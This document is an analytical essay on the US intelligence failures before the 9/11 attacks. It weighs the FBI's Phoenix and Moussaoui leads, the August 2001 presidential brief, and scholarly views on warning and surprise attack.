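Rank discouraged people from going around an obstacle. Samit said that when he challenged Martin, he was told not to question Martin or the unit chief. Earlier, when the unit chief told him not to open a criminal investigation, Samit felt that as an entry-level agent he was in no position to argue. Roy had been acting head of the office for only a few weeks and had no background in counterterrorism, which may explain why he did not call Rolince, though the commission gives no reason.

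Research on communication at work suggests that such reluctance is common. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, describes an experiment in which students learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. They were much less likely to say which kind it was when the news was bad. The students had not caused the bad news and had no boss to fear, so people may hold back even when they have little to lose.

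Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen in a negative light, for example as a complainer. The study was small and relied on people's own accounts, but the fear was realistic in the Minneapolis office. A former unit chief told the inspector general that the office's counterterrorism squad had a reputation for saying "the sky is falling."

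These studies help explain why Roy stopped where he did. They explain much less about Martin, who had heard the warning repeatedly and disagreed with it, or about the Phoenix memo, which stalled because of a heavy workload and a poor computer system. Encouraging employees to speak up would have made little difference in either case.

### Neither lead described the plot

Williams was thinking mainly of people who might study aviation, get jobs in the industry and then plant a bomb or sabotage an aircraft, and was not warning about suicide pilots. The commission did not believe that acting promptly on his memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found no intentional misconduct at headquarters in the Moussaoui case and concluded that probable cause was not clear. These findings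 undercut Rowley's charge that headquarters sabotaged an obviously adequate request.

Managers also had a great deal to read. The head of the Radical Fundamentalist Unit reviewed 30 to 45 messages a day. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands.

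The objection defeats the claim that headquarters knew about the plot and ignored it, but it does not excuse the fact that no senior official decided how dangerous these leads were. The volume of messages explains why two analysts handled the Phoenix memo, but it also meant that the FBI needed a way to pick out a proposal that only a manager could carry out. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General thought the memo deserved strategic analysis, meaning a study of wider patterns and likely methods of attack. The FBI's last analyst assigned to do that work on Bin Ladin had moved to another unit in July.

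In the Moussaoui case, headquarters spent most of its effort on whether the evidence met the legal test for a search, which is a different question from whether he was dangerous. Martin thought Moussaoui was probably "up to something." Martin could reasonably have opposed the warrant and still told Rolince that a field office believed it had caught a man training to hijack a 747.

Senior attention might also have produced the missing evidence. Ahmed Ressam, who had been convicted of plotting to bomb Los Angeles airport, was already cooperating with investigators in 2001. The FBI learned only after the attacks that he recognised Moussaoui from the training camps in Afghanistan. The commission believed this identification would have ended the deadlock over the warrant. The FBI could have asked Ressam about Moussaoui in August without a warrant or another agency's help, but nobody who could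 see both cases had made Moussaoui a priority.

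## The view that the warning reached the President and was not acted on

While the leads from Phoenix and Minneapolis stalled inside the FBI, a general warning reached the President with little difficulty. By 6 August 2001 the CIA had put 36 items about Bin Ladin or al Qaeda in the President's Daily Brief that year, and its director, Tenet, met President Bush every day. On one view of the attacks, warnings were passed up successfully, and leaders knew that al Qaeda was planning something serious but did too little to protect the United States itself.

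In *The 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2011), the intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin argues that the attacks were more a failure of policy than of strategic analysis. The 9/11 Commission had criticised the lack of a National Intelligence Estimate (a formal joint assessment by the agencies) on terrorism in the years just before the attacks. Marrin argues that policymakers already understood the threat, so another assessment would probably have changed little.

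### The reports from March to August

At the end of March 2001, the intelligence agencies issued an advisory warning of a heightened threat of Sunni extremist attacks on American facilities and personnel. Reports multiplied over the next four months. The titles below come from the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief, the more widely circulated of the two daily briefs, and the 9/11 Commission lists them in its notes.

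| Date in 2001 | Title | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | "Bin Ladin Planning Multiple Operations" | The FBI had just asked its field offices for information on Sunni extremists |
| 3 May | "Bin Ladin Public Profile May Presage Attack" | An informant told the FBI of plans to attack London, Boston and New York, a claim it later discredited |
| 26 May | "Bin Ladin Network's Plans Advancing" | An anonymous caller had told an American embassy of a planned attack inside the United States |
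| 23 June | "Bin Ladin Attacks May be Imminent" | The CIA warned its station chiefs of a possible suicide attack within days |
| 25 June | "Bin Ladin and Associates Making Near-Term Threats" | Clarke counted six reports of a pending attack |
| 30 June | "Bin Ladin Planning High-Profile Attacks" and "Bin Ladin Threats Are Real" | Saudi Arabia declared its highest level of terror alert |
| 13 July | "Bin Ladin Plans Delayed but Not Abandoned" | Tenet had briefed Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, three days earlier |
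| 25 July | "One Bin Ladin Operation Delayed, Others Ongoing" | Clarke reported two days later that the spike in reports had stopped |
| 7 August | "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" | Bush had received a fuller version the day before |

Bush's own brief drew on similar reports, but almost all of it remains secret. The White House let only three commissioners and the commission's executive director read the relevant articles, and their summary for the other commissioners could quote only the 6 August article. They reported that the spring briefings mentioned general threats to America, but that every specific threat was overseas.

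On 29 May Clarke wrote to Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, that attacks were likely and that afterwards "we will wonder what more we could have done to stop them." A month later he wrote that al Qaeda's activity "had reached a crescendo". He added that analysts at four agencies agreed with him that a major attack was likely in July.

The government responded strongly abroad. The military raised the alert for its troops in six countries to the highest level, and the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain. The State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. American officials helped launch operations against al Qaeda cells involving 20 countries, and Vice President Dick Cheney called the Saudi crown prince to ask for help. Leaders evidently believed the reports and could act on them without knowing the date or the exact target. This suggests that they did not simply ignore the warning, and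 it makes the lack of similar measures at home harder to excuse.

### "The system was blinking red"

Tenet used this phrase in an interview with the commission in January 2004. He meant that threat reports were arriving from many places at once and were about as serious as he could imagine. By late July, he said, it could not "get any worse." But he did not know what al Qaeda was about to do, and few of the reports gave a time, place, method or target.

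Some officials were sceptical. Hadley told Tenet in July that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, questioned the reporting and wondered whether Bin Ladin was trying to study American reactions. Tenet replied that he had already dealt with the Defense Department's questions and found the reports convincing. Clarke had considered a similar possibility in June and rejected it, because he thought al Qaeda's activity was too sophisticated to be merely psychological warfare.

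The sceptics were wrong about the danger, but they had some grounds for doubt. Clarke and others had particularly feared an attack on the Fourth of July, but none came. It is also unclear how much of the reporting concerned the hijackings. According to the 9/11 Commission's preliminary staff statement *Threats and Responses in 2001*, CIA analysts later thought that some reports might have referred to other operations, such as the planned murder of the Afghan commander Ahmed Shah Massoud.

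A senior official in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the 9/11 Commission that he and a colleague were considering resigning to go public with their concerns, which suggests they did not believe their superiors were dealing with the threat. But Tenet, who spoke to the President far more often than they did, felt that Bush and other officials grasped the urgency. These impressions could both be accurate if the leaders understood the danger but ordered too little in response.

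### The meeting of 10 July

The most disputed warning of the summer came on 10 July, when Tenet and Black, the head of the Counterterrorist Center, went to see Rice. According to the journalist Bob Woodward's *State of Denial* (2006), as summarised by the security news site OODA Loop (2006), Black showed Tenet a mass of fragments from intercepts and other secret sources. Tenet found the case so compelling that he decided to go to the White House immediately and called Rice from the car.

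Woodward wrote that the two men remembered the session as the "starkest warning they had given the White House" on al Qaeda, according to The New York Sun's *Records Confirm Rice Was Warned Prior to 9/11*. He also wrote that they felt they were not getting through to Rice. She called the account "simply ludicrous", as UPI (2006) reported, and said she did not recall the specific meeting. Hours later, her spokesman, Sean McCormack, said White House records confirmed the meeting, according to History News Network's *Records Show Tenet Briefed Rice on Al Qaeda Threat*.

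McCormack said that the information was a good summary of the previous weeks' reporting and contained nothing new. He added that Rice had asked the CIA to give the same material to Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and Attorney General John Ashcroft. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, has the White House rebuttal containing these statements.

Tenet's accounts differ in tone. In January 2004 he told the commission that he had warned Rice of an imminent threat and believed she took it seriously, according to HeraldNet's *Rice disputes report of terror warning*. In his memoir three years later, he wrote that the intelligence he received that day "literally made my hair stand on end", as The Washington Post (2007) reported. The earlier statement is better evidence of how Rice reacted, because he made it before Woodward's book caused the meeting to be publicly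 disputed. The commission left the meeting out of its final report even though Tenet had described it to them, so the report is an incomplete record of what Rice heard.

These accounts agree that the CIA's director could reach the national security adviser at short notice and tell her what worried him. They differ on how alarming he was and how she took it. If McCormack was right, she responded by having the material sent to two more members of the cabinet, but without telling anyone what to do with it.

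In her memoir, Rice recalls discussing the threat every day, according to a passage quoted in an article reposted on the blog Northwoods Ministries. The government had already raised threat levels for Americans overseas, and she wrote, "I thought we were doing what needed to be done."

### The President's brief of 6 August

During the spring and summer Bush asked his CIA briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered with the article of 6 August, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the first of that year's items on al Qaeda devoted to an attack inside the country. Two of the analysts who worked on it saw it as a chance to tell the President that they considered the danger current and serious.

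The text, which War on the Rocks' *'Bin Ladin Determined To Strike'* (2021) reprints, mixes old reports with newer ones:

- **Reports from earlier years.** Bin Ladin had wanted to attack the United States since 1997. After American missile strikes in 1998 he told followers that he wanted to retaliate in Washington. A source said the same year that one of his cells in New York was recruiting young Muslim Americans. Ahmed Ressam, caught in 1999, had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport.
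- **Judgements about al Qaeda.** The group prepared attacks years in advance and setbacks did not deter it. Its members had lived in or travelled to the United States for years, and it apparently had a support structure there.
- **Current information.** The FBI had noticed suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. It was conducting about 70 full investigations that it considered related to Bin Ladin. The CIA and the FBI were also looking into the anonymous call to the embassy, in the United Arab Emirates, about a group planning attacks with explosives.

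The analysts hedged much of this. They could not corroborate some of the "more sensational" reports, such as a 1998 claim that Bin Ladin wanted to hijack an American aircraft to win the release of prisoners. The phrase "consistent with" also left room for innocent explanations. A critique in Saylor Academy's *Memo Example*, a teaching text, complains that the item did not show the President how confident the analysts were or give him anything he could act on.

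A more basic weakness is that the article never directly states what its analysts most wanted to convey, that the danger of an attack in the United States was current and serious. The title comes close, but a reader had to infer this view from the evidence, most of which was several years old. The drafting therefore weakened the warning before Bush had a chance to respond to it.

### What the current information was worth

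The 9/11 Commission later investigated every assertion in the article, and the newest ones proved to be poorly supported. The only report from that period that mentioned hijackings came from someone who had walked into an FBI office and whom officials judged a fabricator. Nobody could corroborate the call to the embassy.

The surveillance in New York involved two men, whom the White House described as Yemenis, and photographs of two buildings that housed FBI offices. The man with the camera said a co-worker in Indiana wanted the pictures. The co-worker fled when he learned the FBI was asking about him, and agents never identified him. The FBI closed the case in 2003 because it could not connect the men to terrorism.

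The figure of 70 investigations exaggerated how much the FBI was doing. It included fund-raising cases and counted each person connected with an investigation as a separate investigation. One case concerned a dead man, four concerned people already long in custody, and the FBI had closed eight others well before August.

A CIA analyst had written up the FBI's material and sent a draft to an FBI analyst, the one person whose job was to check the FBI's part of the article. In a small case of unvetted piping, the CIA then added the figure to the final version, which went to the President without the FBI analyst seeing it.

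Bush told the commission that he found the 70 investigations "heartening". A leader who reads that al Qaeda has supporters in the country and then that the FBI has 70 cases open can reasonably suppose that someone is dealing with the problem. Bush could not remember the details of any follow-up by Rice. Asking the FBI what the investigations were would have revealed that the count was inflated.

### The brief of 7 August

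The next day's Senior Executive Intelligence Brief had the same title and went to a wider group. The declassified text of the CIA's *Terrorism* (2001) repeats the history of Bin Ladin's ambitions almost word for word but leaves out the suspected preparations for hijackings, the surveillance in New York, the call to the embassy and the 70 investigations. Associated Press reporter John Solomon pointed out in *Officials* (2004) that senior policymakers therefore missed most of the recent threat information.

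John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, gave the commission three reasons for the omission: the CIA wanted to protect continuing investigations, had received the FBI's information only orally, and had no clear rules about what the wider brief should contain.

The head of the FBI, like Clarke, received only this version. The CIA was therefore withholding information about the FBI's own work from the official who ran it and was well placed to notice that the figure was wrong. This was a horizontal failure within an episode that people usually describe as a failure to act. The failure was limited, because Clarke's interagency group had already discussed the call to the embassy in May.

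The article did not prompt Clarke's group or any other part of the National Security Council to meet to discuss the possibility of an attack inside the country. The commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed that possibility again before 11 September.

They had further occasions to do so. Tenet visited Bush in Texas on 17 August and attended briefings with him from 31 August to 10 September. In late August a foreign intelligence service reported that Abu Zubaydah, an associate of Bin Ladin, was considering attacks in the United States, though it gave no target, date or method. Tenet, who by then had also heard about Moussaoui, does not recall raising the domestic threat with the President.

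### Was it history or a warning?

In public testimony in April 2004, Rice told the commission that the August article was "historical". Two days later the White House declassified it, and an official told The Washington Times (2004) that 14 of its 17 sentences were historical.

Philip Zelikow's *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (2022) gives the fullest statement of Bush's own view. Zelikow, the commission's executive director, wrote it from notes of an Oval Office meeting on 29 April 2004, and the government kept it secret for 18 years. Nobody recorded the meeting and the notes are not verbatim, but according to The Intercept (2022) they are the only known official record of it.

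Bush said the article was "historical in nature" and told him what he already knew, that al Qaeda was dangerous and wanted to attack America. He stressed that he had asked for it himself. He said that each morning he asked Tenet and his advisers what the government was doing about a threat, but they described only threats overseas. If anyone had told him of a cell inside the country, he said, he would have ordered it destroyed. He added that his officials were preparing a long-term strategy to eliminate al Qaeda, but conceded that it would not have stopped the attacks.

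The President's defence is strongest on what he could have ordered, because nobody had told him about Mihdhar and Hazmi or explained how al Qaeda might use aircraft as weapons. According to the notes, he said that "Presidents had to rely on real information" and could not go around imagining threats.

It is weaker on what the article contained. The official's count is accurate if it sorts sentences by the age of their evidence, but old evidence can support a judgement about the present. One of the "historical" sentences explains that Bin Ladin prepares operations years in advance. If that is true, one would expect to find signs of a 2001 attack in reports from 1998. Bush's memory that nobody had mentioned a cell also does not fit well with the article, which described a cell in New York, from an old source, and a group of supporters said to be planning attacks in the country.

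Clarke had been more direct than the article, but his warnings went to Rice. In January 2001 he sent her a strategy paper warning that al Qaeda had a presence in the United States, and in March he told her that he thought there were terrorist cells in the country. The commission noted that he was relying on past cases and had no new reporting. If Bush's memory is right, Rice, his national security adviser, did not pass this warning on to him, which would be a vertical failure one level below the President.

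That possibility also bears on the harshest reading of the 2022 release. Bunk's *Secret 9/11 Memo Reveals Bush Rewriting The History of The 9/11 Attacks* argues that other records contradict Bush's claim that he did not know of plans to strike the country. The August article does contradict the broadest form of that claim, but Clarke's messages show only what Rice knew.

### Eichenwald's earlier briefs

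In *The Deafness Before the Storm*, a *New York Times* essay of September 2012, the journalist Kurt Eichenwald argued that the August article was the wrong one to study. He had read excerpts from earlier daily briefs that the White House had refused to release and found them more alarming. He reported that by 1 May the CIA had told the White House that "a group presently in the United States" was planning an attack (passage reproduced on the blog emptywheel, 2012). On 22 June the daily brief reported that al Qaeda's strikes could be "imminent", but some in the administration considered the warning bluster.

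Eichenwald accepted that the "historical" reading of the 6 August article had some validity if one read only that article. Someone who had also read the earlier briefs would see it as the latest in a series, and Bush told the commission that he had read every one about al Qaeda. This is probably the best reply to the count of 14 sentences, because the President had already read about the subject.

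The new evidence adds less to the case than the essay suggests. Gawker objected that most of it had been public for nearly a decade, and the June warning does closely match the titles the commission had already published. The 1 May report would matter more, because Bush insisted that no brief before 6 August had described a threat in America. The commission called the August article the first "devoted to" such an attack, so an earlier brief could have mentioned one in passing. But Eichenwald's quotation does not show who in the White House saw the May report or how reliable its source was.

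The government could settle some of this by releasing the other briefs and more of the commission's interviews. As of February 2026, it had still not released the interviews with other senior national security officials, according to *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), a statement by the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President on such releases.

### Directions that did not reach the field

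Whatever the President understood, very little information was passed back down. On 5 July Clarke met representatives of seven agencies, including the FBI, the FAA, the Coast Guard and the immigration service, and the CIA briefed them on the threat. Those who attended recalled being told not to disseminate the information, which they took to mean that they could brief their superiors but not send advisories to the field. A National Security Council official remembered telling them to "do what you can", within the limits of classification.

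The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share with field offices but never received one. The customs representative got around the restriction by sending a general advisory based only on historical facts, such as Ressam's arrest. His advisory shows that the agencies could have alerted their staff without revealing secrets, if someone had asked them to.

Four days later, 37 officials from 27 agencies and organisations attended a briefing on the security of federal buildings. The speakers told them to "exercise extreme vigilance" and left each agency to decide whether it needed more protection.

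The FBI's messages were similarly vague. On 2 July it told state and local police that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack in the United States, but that it could not rule one out. It suggested no specific measures. On 19 July Pickard, the acting director, told the heads of all the field offices to have their evidence response teams ready to respond after an attack, but he did not ask them to look for plots.

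The commission's staff visited field offices and found little evidence that concern had spread beyond New York. The head of the Miami office said he learned how serious the threat had been only after 11 September. A supervisor of an international terrorism squad in Washington said he had not known of any increased threat that summer, and his squad took no special action.

This silence was partly a horizontal failure, even though the message needed to pass down from leaders to field agents. These agents were the most likely to hold other relevant information, but they could not judge the importance of what they saw without knowing what their leaders feared. The officials who did know also failed to act when they gave no order to search for plots.

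None of the security directives the FAA issued that summer strengthened checkpoints or security aboard aircraft. The agency held 27 special briefings for airlines between May and 11 September. Two covered hijackings overseas, and none covered the use of aircraft as weapons. A presentation it gave to airlines and airports mentioned suicide hijackings, but added that "fortunately" nothing indicated that any group was considering them.

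Officials also disagree about how receptive the Justice Department was. Pickard said that after two briefings Ashcroft told him he did not want to hear about the threats any more. Ashcroft and the two aides who were present denied this, and the commission could not resolve the dispute. In either account, Ashcroft did not ask the FBI what it was doing or give it any specific task. He said he had assumed it was doing what was necessary, and acknowledged that in retrospect this was a dangerous assumption.

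Other leaders made similar assumptions. Rice believed that the FBI had ordered its field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists and contact informants, but the FBI could find no record of receiving such an instruction. The closest match was a 13 April message in which the FBI asked for information on Sunni extremists but did not suggest a threat inside the country.

Bush told the commission that Andrew Card, his chief of staff, was responsible for the domestic agencies, as Rice was for foreign policy. Hadley said that he and Rice had relied on Clarke's group to connect foreign and domestic threats. Four days after the attacks, Clarke wrote to Rice that the domestic agencies had known his group expected a major attack, possibly in the United States. But his deputy, Roger Cressey, said that the group had not told them how to respond. He said that agencies working overseas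 already had a "playbook" for such threats. The domestic agencies had none, and nobody told them to write one.

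## Whether better sharing or better reporting upward would have stopped the attacks

The breakdowns behind all three views are well documented, so proving that one of them happened does not settle which mattered most. The views differ on what would have happened if officials had fixed only one problem. One way to test them is to look at ten "operational opportunities" that the 9/11 Commission thought the CIA and the FBI had missed. The commission listed them by date and did not classify them, so the last column sorts them using this report's definitions.

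| No. | Date | Missed opportunity | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2000 | The CIA did not watchlist Mihdhar or tell the FBI about his American visa | Horizontal |
| 2 | January 2000 | The CIA made no plan to follow Mihdhar and his companions from country to country | Planning |
| 3 | March 2000 | The CIA did not watchlist Hazmi or tell the FBI that he had flown to Los Angeles | Horizontal |
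| 4 | January 2001 | The CIA did not tell the FBI that a source had placed Khallad at the Kuala Lumpur meeting | Horizontal |
| 5 | May 2001 | A CIA official who reread the old cables did not tell the FBI what they contained | Horizontal |
| 6 | June 2001 | CIA and FBI officials did not give the *Cole* investigators everything they knew about the meeting | Horizontal |
| 7 | August 2001 | The FBI did not see why Mihdhar and Hazmi mattered, and gave the search too little priority | Mixed |
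| 8 | August 2001 | FBI headquarters did not see why Moussaoui mattered, share enough about him or involve senior officials | Mixed |
| 9 | August 2001 | The CIA did not connect its reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and "Mukhtar" | Analysis |
| 10 | August 2001 | The CIA and the FBI did not connect Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui to the general threat reports | Alarm and cases not joined |

Five of the ten items on the list are horizontal and none is purely vertical, but this only weakly supports the view that agencies failed to tell one another. All five concern the same two men, so the count mostly reflects how often officials repeated one omission. The list also leaves out the Phoenix memo, which no manager at headquarters saw. It covers only operations, so it omits anything the President or his cabinet might have ordered.

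### The alarm and the cases

The tenth opportunity matters most to the distinction between horizontal and vertical failure. Leaders who were alarmed about an attack did not know about the individual cases, and the officers working on those cases were unaware of the alarm.

Dale Watson, who ran counterterrorism at the FBI, had expected an attack on 4 July and felt deeply that something was going to happen. He told the 9/11 Commission that the threat information was "nebulous" and that he wished he had had 500 analysts working on it instead of two. By late August his division was handling both Moussaoui's case and the search for Mihdhar. The commission found no evidence that anyone had briefed him on Moussaoui, or that anyone above the deputy chief of a section had substantively discussed the search. The people working on these leads did not connect them to the reports that worried their leaders.

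Fixing only one channel would not have closed this gap. If the CIA had told the FBI everything about Mihdhar and Hazmi, agents in Minneapolis would still not have known how worried officials in Washington were. If headquarters had passed every lead up to Watson, he would have heard about Moussaoui, but the CIA would still not have shared Mihdhar's and Hazmi's names until late August. For anyone to connect the cases to the wider threat, leads had to reach people like Watson, and field agents had to learn of the alarm in Washington.

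Even someone who had both could miss the connection. The CIA official known as "John" had both in May, when the threat reports sent him back to the old cables, and his curiosity eventually led a colleague to discover that the two men had entered the country. Tenet had both in August and made no connection, although the day after his briefing on Moussaoui, the CIA sent a cable to London and Paris that described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker". John was looking for something, while Tenet was being briefed on a case that he thought belonged to the FBI.

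The 9/11 Commission thought the CIA could have given more people something to look for. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks, with four basic steps:

1. Imagine how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where possible.
4. Prepare defences, or at least something that would trigger an earlier warning.

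The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analyzed how terrorists might use aircraft as weapons or what signs would warn of such an attack. If it had, the commission believed, it would soon have seen that terrorists needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, and suspicious flight training could have become one of the warning signs. An analyst who received the Phoenix memo would then have had a reason to pass it on, even without knowing about Moussaoui or the reports reaching the President.

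This is a good answer to the problem of junior staff who cannot see the whole picture, but the commission knew in hindsight which scenario to analyse. Before the attacks, analysts had to imagine the right scenario and also take it seriously. In August 1999, FAA analysts considered a "suicide hijacking operation" but judged it unlikely because they assumed that al Qaeda would hijack an aircraft to bargain for prisoners, which a suicide attack would not allow.

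### What might have stopped the plot

The commission did not think that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would, by itself, have prevented the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives could not enter the United States. Letting them in and following them might have achieved more if the FBI had been patient. But agents might have lost track of them, and intelligence officials might have doubted that the FBI could manage such a long operation.

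The 9/11 Commission believed that the FBI might have found both men in August 2001, since they had used their true names in the United States, but that this would have taken more people, a different approach, and luck as well as skill. Many FBI witnesses said that even if agents had found the men, they could only have followed them onto the planes. The commission disagreed, because the government could have held them for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the *Cole* case. Detaining them could have been enough to derail the plan, and questioning them or tracing their money might have led to other hijackers.

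If the CIA had told the FBI about the two men in January 2000, investigators would have had about twenty months to find the rest of the plot, but al Qaeda would have had just as long to replace the men. Arrests in late August 2001 would have given both sides only days or weeks. The commission did not make this comparison, but its separate judgements suggest that early sharing would have been valuable mainly if the FBI had used the time to investigate.

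The best evidence that a stronger effort would have helped in the Moussaoui case comes from Britain. The FBI's representative in London delivered a request for information about him by hand on 21 August, and his office mentioned it again in passing on 3 September, after a meeting on something more urgent. The British did not make the request a priority. After the attacks the Americans asked again, and on 13 September the British received new intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp, which they shared that day. The commission wrote that if this had been available in late August, the case would "almost certainly" have received intense attention from senior officials. A call from a senior official in Washington might have persuaded the British to look sooner, which supports the argument for reporting upward.

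The commission was less confident about what that attention would have uncovered. Moussaoui had received money from Ramzi Binalshibh, whose contacts led to the core of the plot, but tracing that link would have required quick and substantial help from Germany. Publicity about Moussaoui's arrest and a possible hijacking might also have derailed the plot. Someone would have had to decide to make the arrest public, but could have done so without a search of his laptop or proof of a link to al Qaeda.

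Those who think leaders failed to act can point to measures that would have worked without knowing a suspect's name. The 9/11 Commission thought that any serious study of suicide hijacking could have led the FAA to harden cockpit doors, put air marshals on domestic flights, search passengers whom its screening system had flagged, and warn crews to expect a different kind of hijacking. A stronger door would have hindered any hijacker, including a replacement. But these measures were expensive, and the government would have needed to start them months before the attacks. Changing policy towards al Qaeda would have taken even longer to have an effect. Clarke, who had pressed for a tougher policy, conceded that his advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it at once.

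### The millennium alert

During the millennium alert at the end of 1999, the government came unusually close to getting information through every channel at once. Even the FBI shared information widely, and some intelligence reached local police and airport managers who had not seen such material before. Senior officials and leaders in both houses of Congress paid frequent attention to the threat, especially the threat inside the United States.

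The perceived danger was similar in 2001. That May, Black, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told Rice that the threat was a 7 on a scale of 10, compared with an 8 at the millennium. Reports became more urgent in June and July, but the domestic agencies never mobilised.

Several other things had been different in 1999. People were already nervous about Y2K, a computer problem that might have cut off power and communications at the turn of the year. Jordan then arrested 16 terrorists, two of them American citizens, who were planning bombings there. Soon afterwards a customs agent caught Ressam with explosives at the Canadian border. His arrest was front-page news and dominated television coverage for a week, and worried citizens flooded FBI field offices with calls. Between May and September 2001, newspapers and television carried very little to heighten concern about terrorism.

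The commission accepted that Y2K played a part, but thought shared information was at least as important. Everyone knew that the government had arrested a real terrorist in the United States. But much of the shared information was news of the arrests, so the arrests explain part of the sharing. The customs agent had stopped Ressam because he seemed suspicious, and *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) classifies the arrest as a "chance encounter".

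The alert therefore shows that the government could mobilise at home when a specific case made the general warning concrete. It is much weaker evidence that the free flow of information prevents attacks, because the message about Mihdhar's visa was held up in those same weeks.

### Signals, noise and the limits of reform

Some scholars doubt that either poor sharing or poor upward reporting was the main problem. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor distinguished signals, which point to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or conflicting reports around them. The 9/11 Commission quotes her observation that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure beforehand, when it could mean several things.

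Officials faced plenty of noise in 2001. On 24 May alone, they dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a report of a cell in Canada that might be planning to attack the United States. If noise was the main problem, better sharing and better reporting upward could both have made it worse.

Wohlstetter's account fits the Phoenix memo, which was one theory among a great many messages. It fits Mihdhar less well, because officials had singled him out and put him under surveillance before they lost track of him.

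Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganisation cannot prevent failures of strategic intelligence, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. In his view, leaders' psychology causes more of the major failures than analysts' inability to detect the relevant facts. He argued that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so intelligence failure cannot be separated from policy failure. Betts also thought that the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or merging organisations, either demand too much of leaders' time or create new problems.

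The history of American warning before 2001 supports his point about reforms. In 1992 a major study for the CIA's director recommended strengthening the office of the national intelligence officer for warning. The commission heard that the measures languished under later directors. A review after the millennium alert identified weaknesses in border security, but President Clinton and his advisers left office without making significant improvements.

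Betts's emphasis on leaders' psychology fits this case less well, because Bush and Rice did not dismiss the alarm. They assumed, without checking, that domestic agencies were responding to it. Some failures may well be inevitable, but it doesn't follow that this one was.

### Dahl's comparison of failed and foiled attacks

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, objects that most research looks only at attacks that succeeded. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) he compares failures with successes and concludes that prevention requires a specific warning and a decision-maker willing to listen and act. He argues that general warnings, better analysis and more imagination are not enough.

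Dahl's main military comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American intelligence supplied specific information about Japanese plans, and commanders who had just experienced Pearl Harbor believed it. Burkett (2017), a member of the CIA's history staff who reviewed the book, notes that Dahl thinks Wohlstetter was wrong about Pearl Harbor. Dahl believes the problem was that officials had not collected enough specific intelligence, not that they failed to pick signals out of noise.

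Dahl next tests the argument on nine other military surprises, from the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and then on terrorism. Officials knew that al Qaeda was hostile before it bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, but they lacked a warning specific enough to make them act. They had such a warning in New York in 1993 when, after the first bombing of the World Trade Center, another group planned to attack the United Nations headquarters, two tunnels and other landmarks. The FBI had an informant among the plotters, and agents arrested them as they were mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums.

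The Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 policy brief by Dahl, points out that the same agencies had failed to stop the World Trade Center bombing a few months earlier. The bombing had made officials look for similar groups and take the resulting intelligence seriously. This is one of his best cases because the quality of the warning and officials' receptivity to it changed, while the agencies' organisation stayed the same.

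His data on foiled plots support the same conclusion. In the 2011 article he collected 176 plots against American targets between 1987 and 2010 that had failed or been abandoned. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped 128 of them before the plotters could attempt an attack. The table shows what helped stop them. Some plots appear in more than one row.

| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (of 89) | Overseas plots (of 39) |
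|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted calls, emails or internet activity | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

Human sources helped stop 74% of the domestic plots. Dahl concludes that authorities usually foil plots because someone tells them what the plotters are doing, and rarely because an analyst "connects the dots".

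Dahl acknowledges that because he selected only plots that failed, he cannot tell whether informants and tips were just as common in plots that succeeded. The sample may also over-represent amateurs. He wrote in the 2008 brief that none of the recently disrupted plots involved al Qaeda's "first team", and the methods that exposed careless beginners may not work against trained operatives.

Burkett objects that Dahl lets leaders off too easily, because when they reject a warning, Dahl blames intelligence officials for not making it clear or specific enough. Dahl replies that the harm is just as great whether or not the analysts "called it right". That is true, but it does not show whether the warnings or the leaders' response to them should change. If every rejected warning was too vague by definition, leaders' receptivity cannot explain why any warning was rejected.

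Other reviewers question how comparable his cases are. Herman Reinhold of the Air Force Academy, in a review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, calls the nine short military cases cursory. He asks what American leaders could have done to stop the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 even if they had believed the warnings. Jamie Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel also reviewing the book, argues that military commanders are used to acting on uncertain information, while law enforcement officers want evidence that will stand up in court. This difference helps explain why, in 2001, the Fifth Fleet left port on a general warning while FBI headquarters debated whether its evidence against Moussaoui would justify a search.

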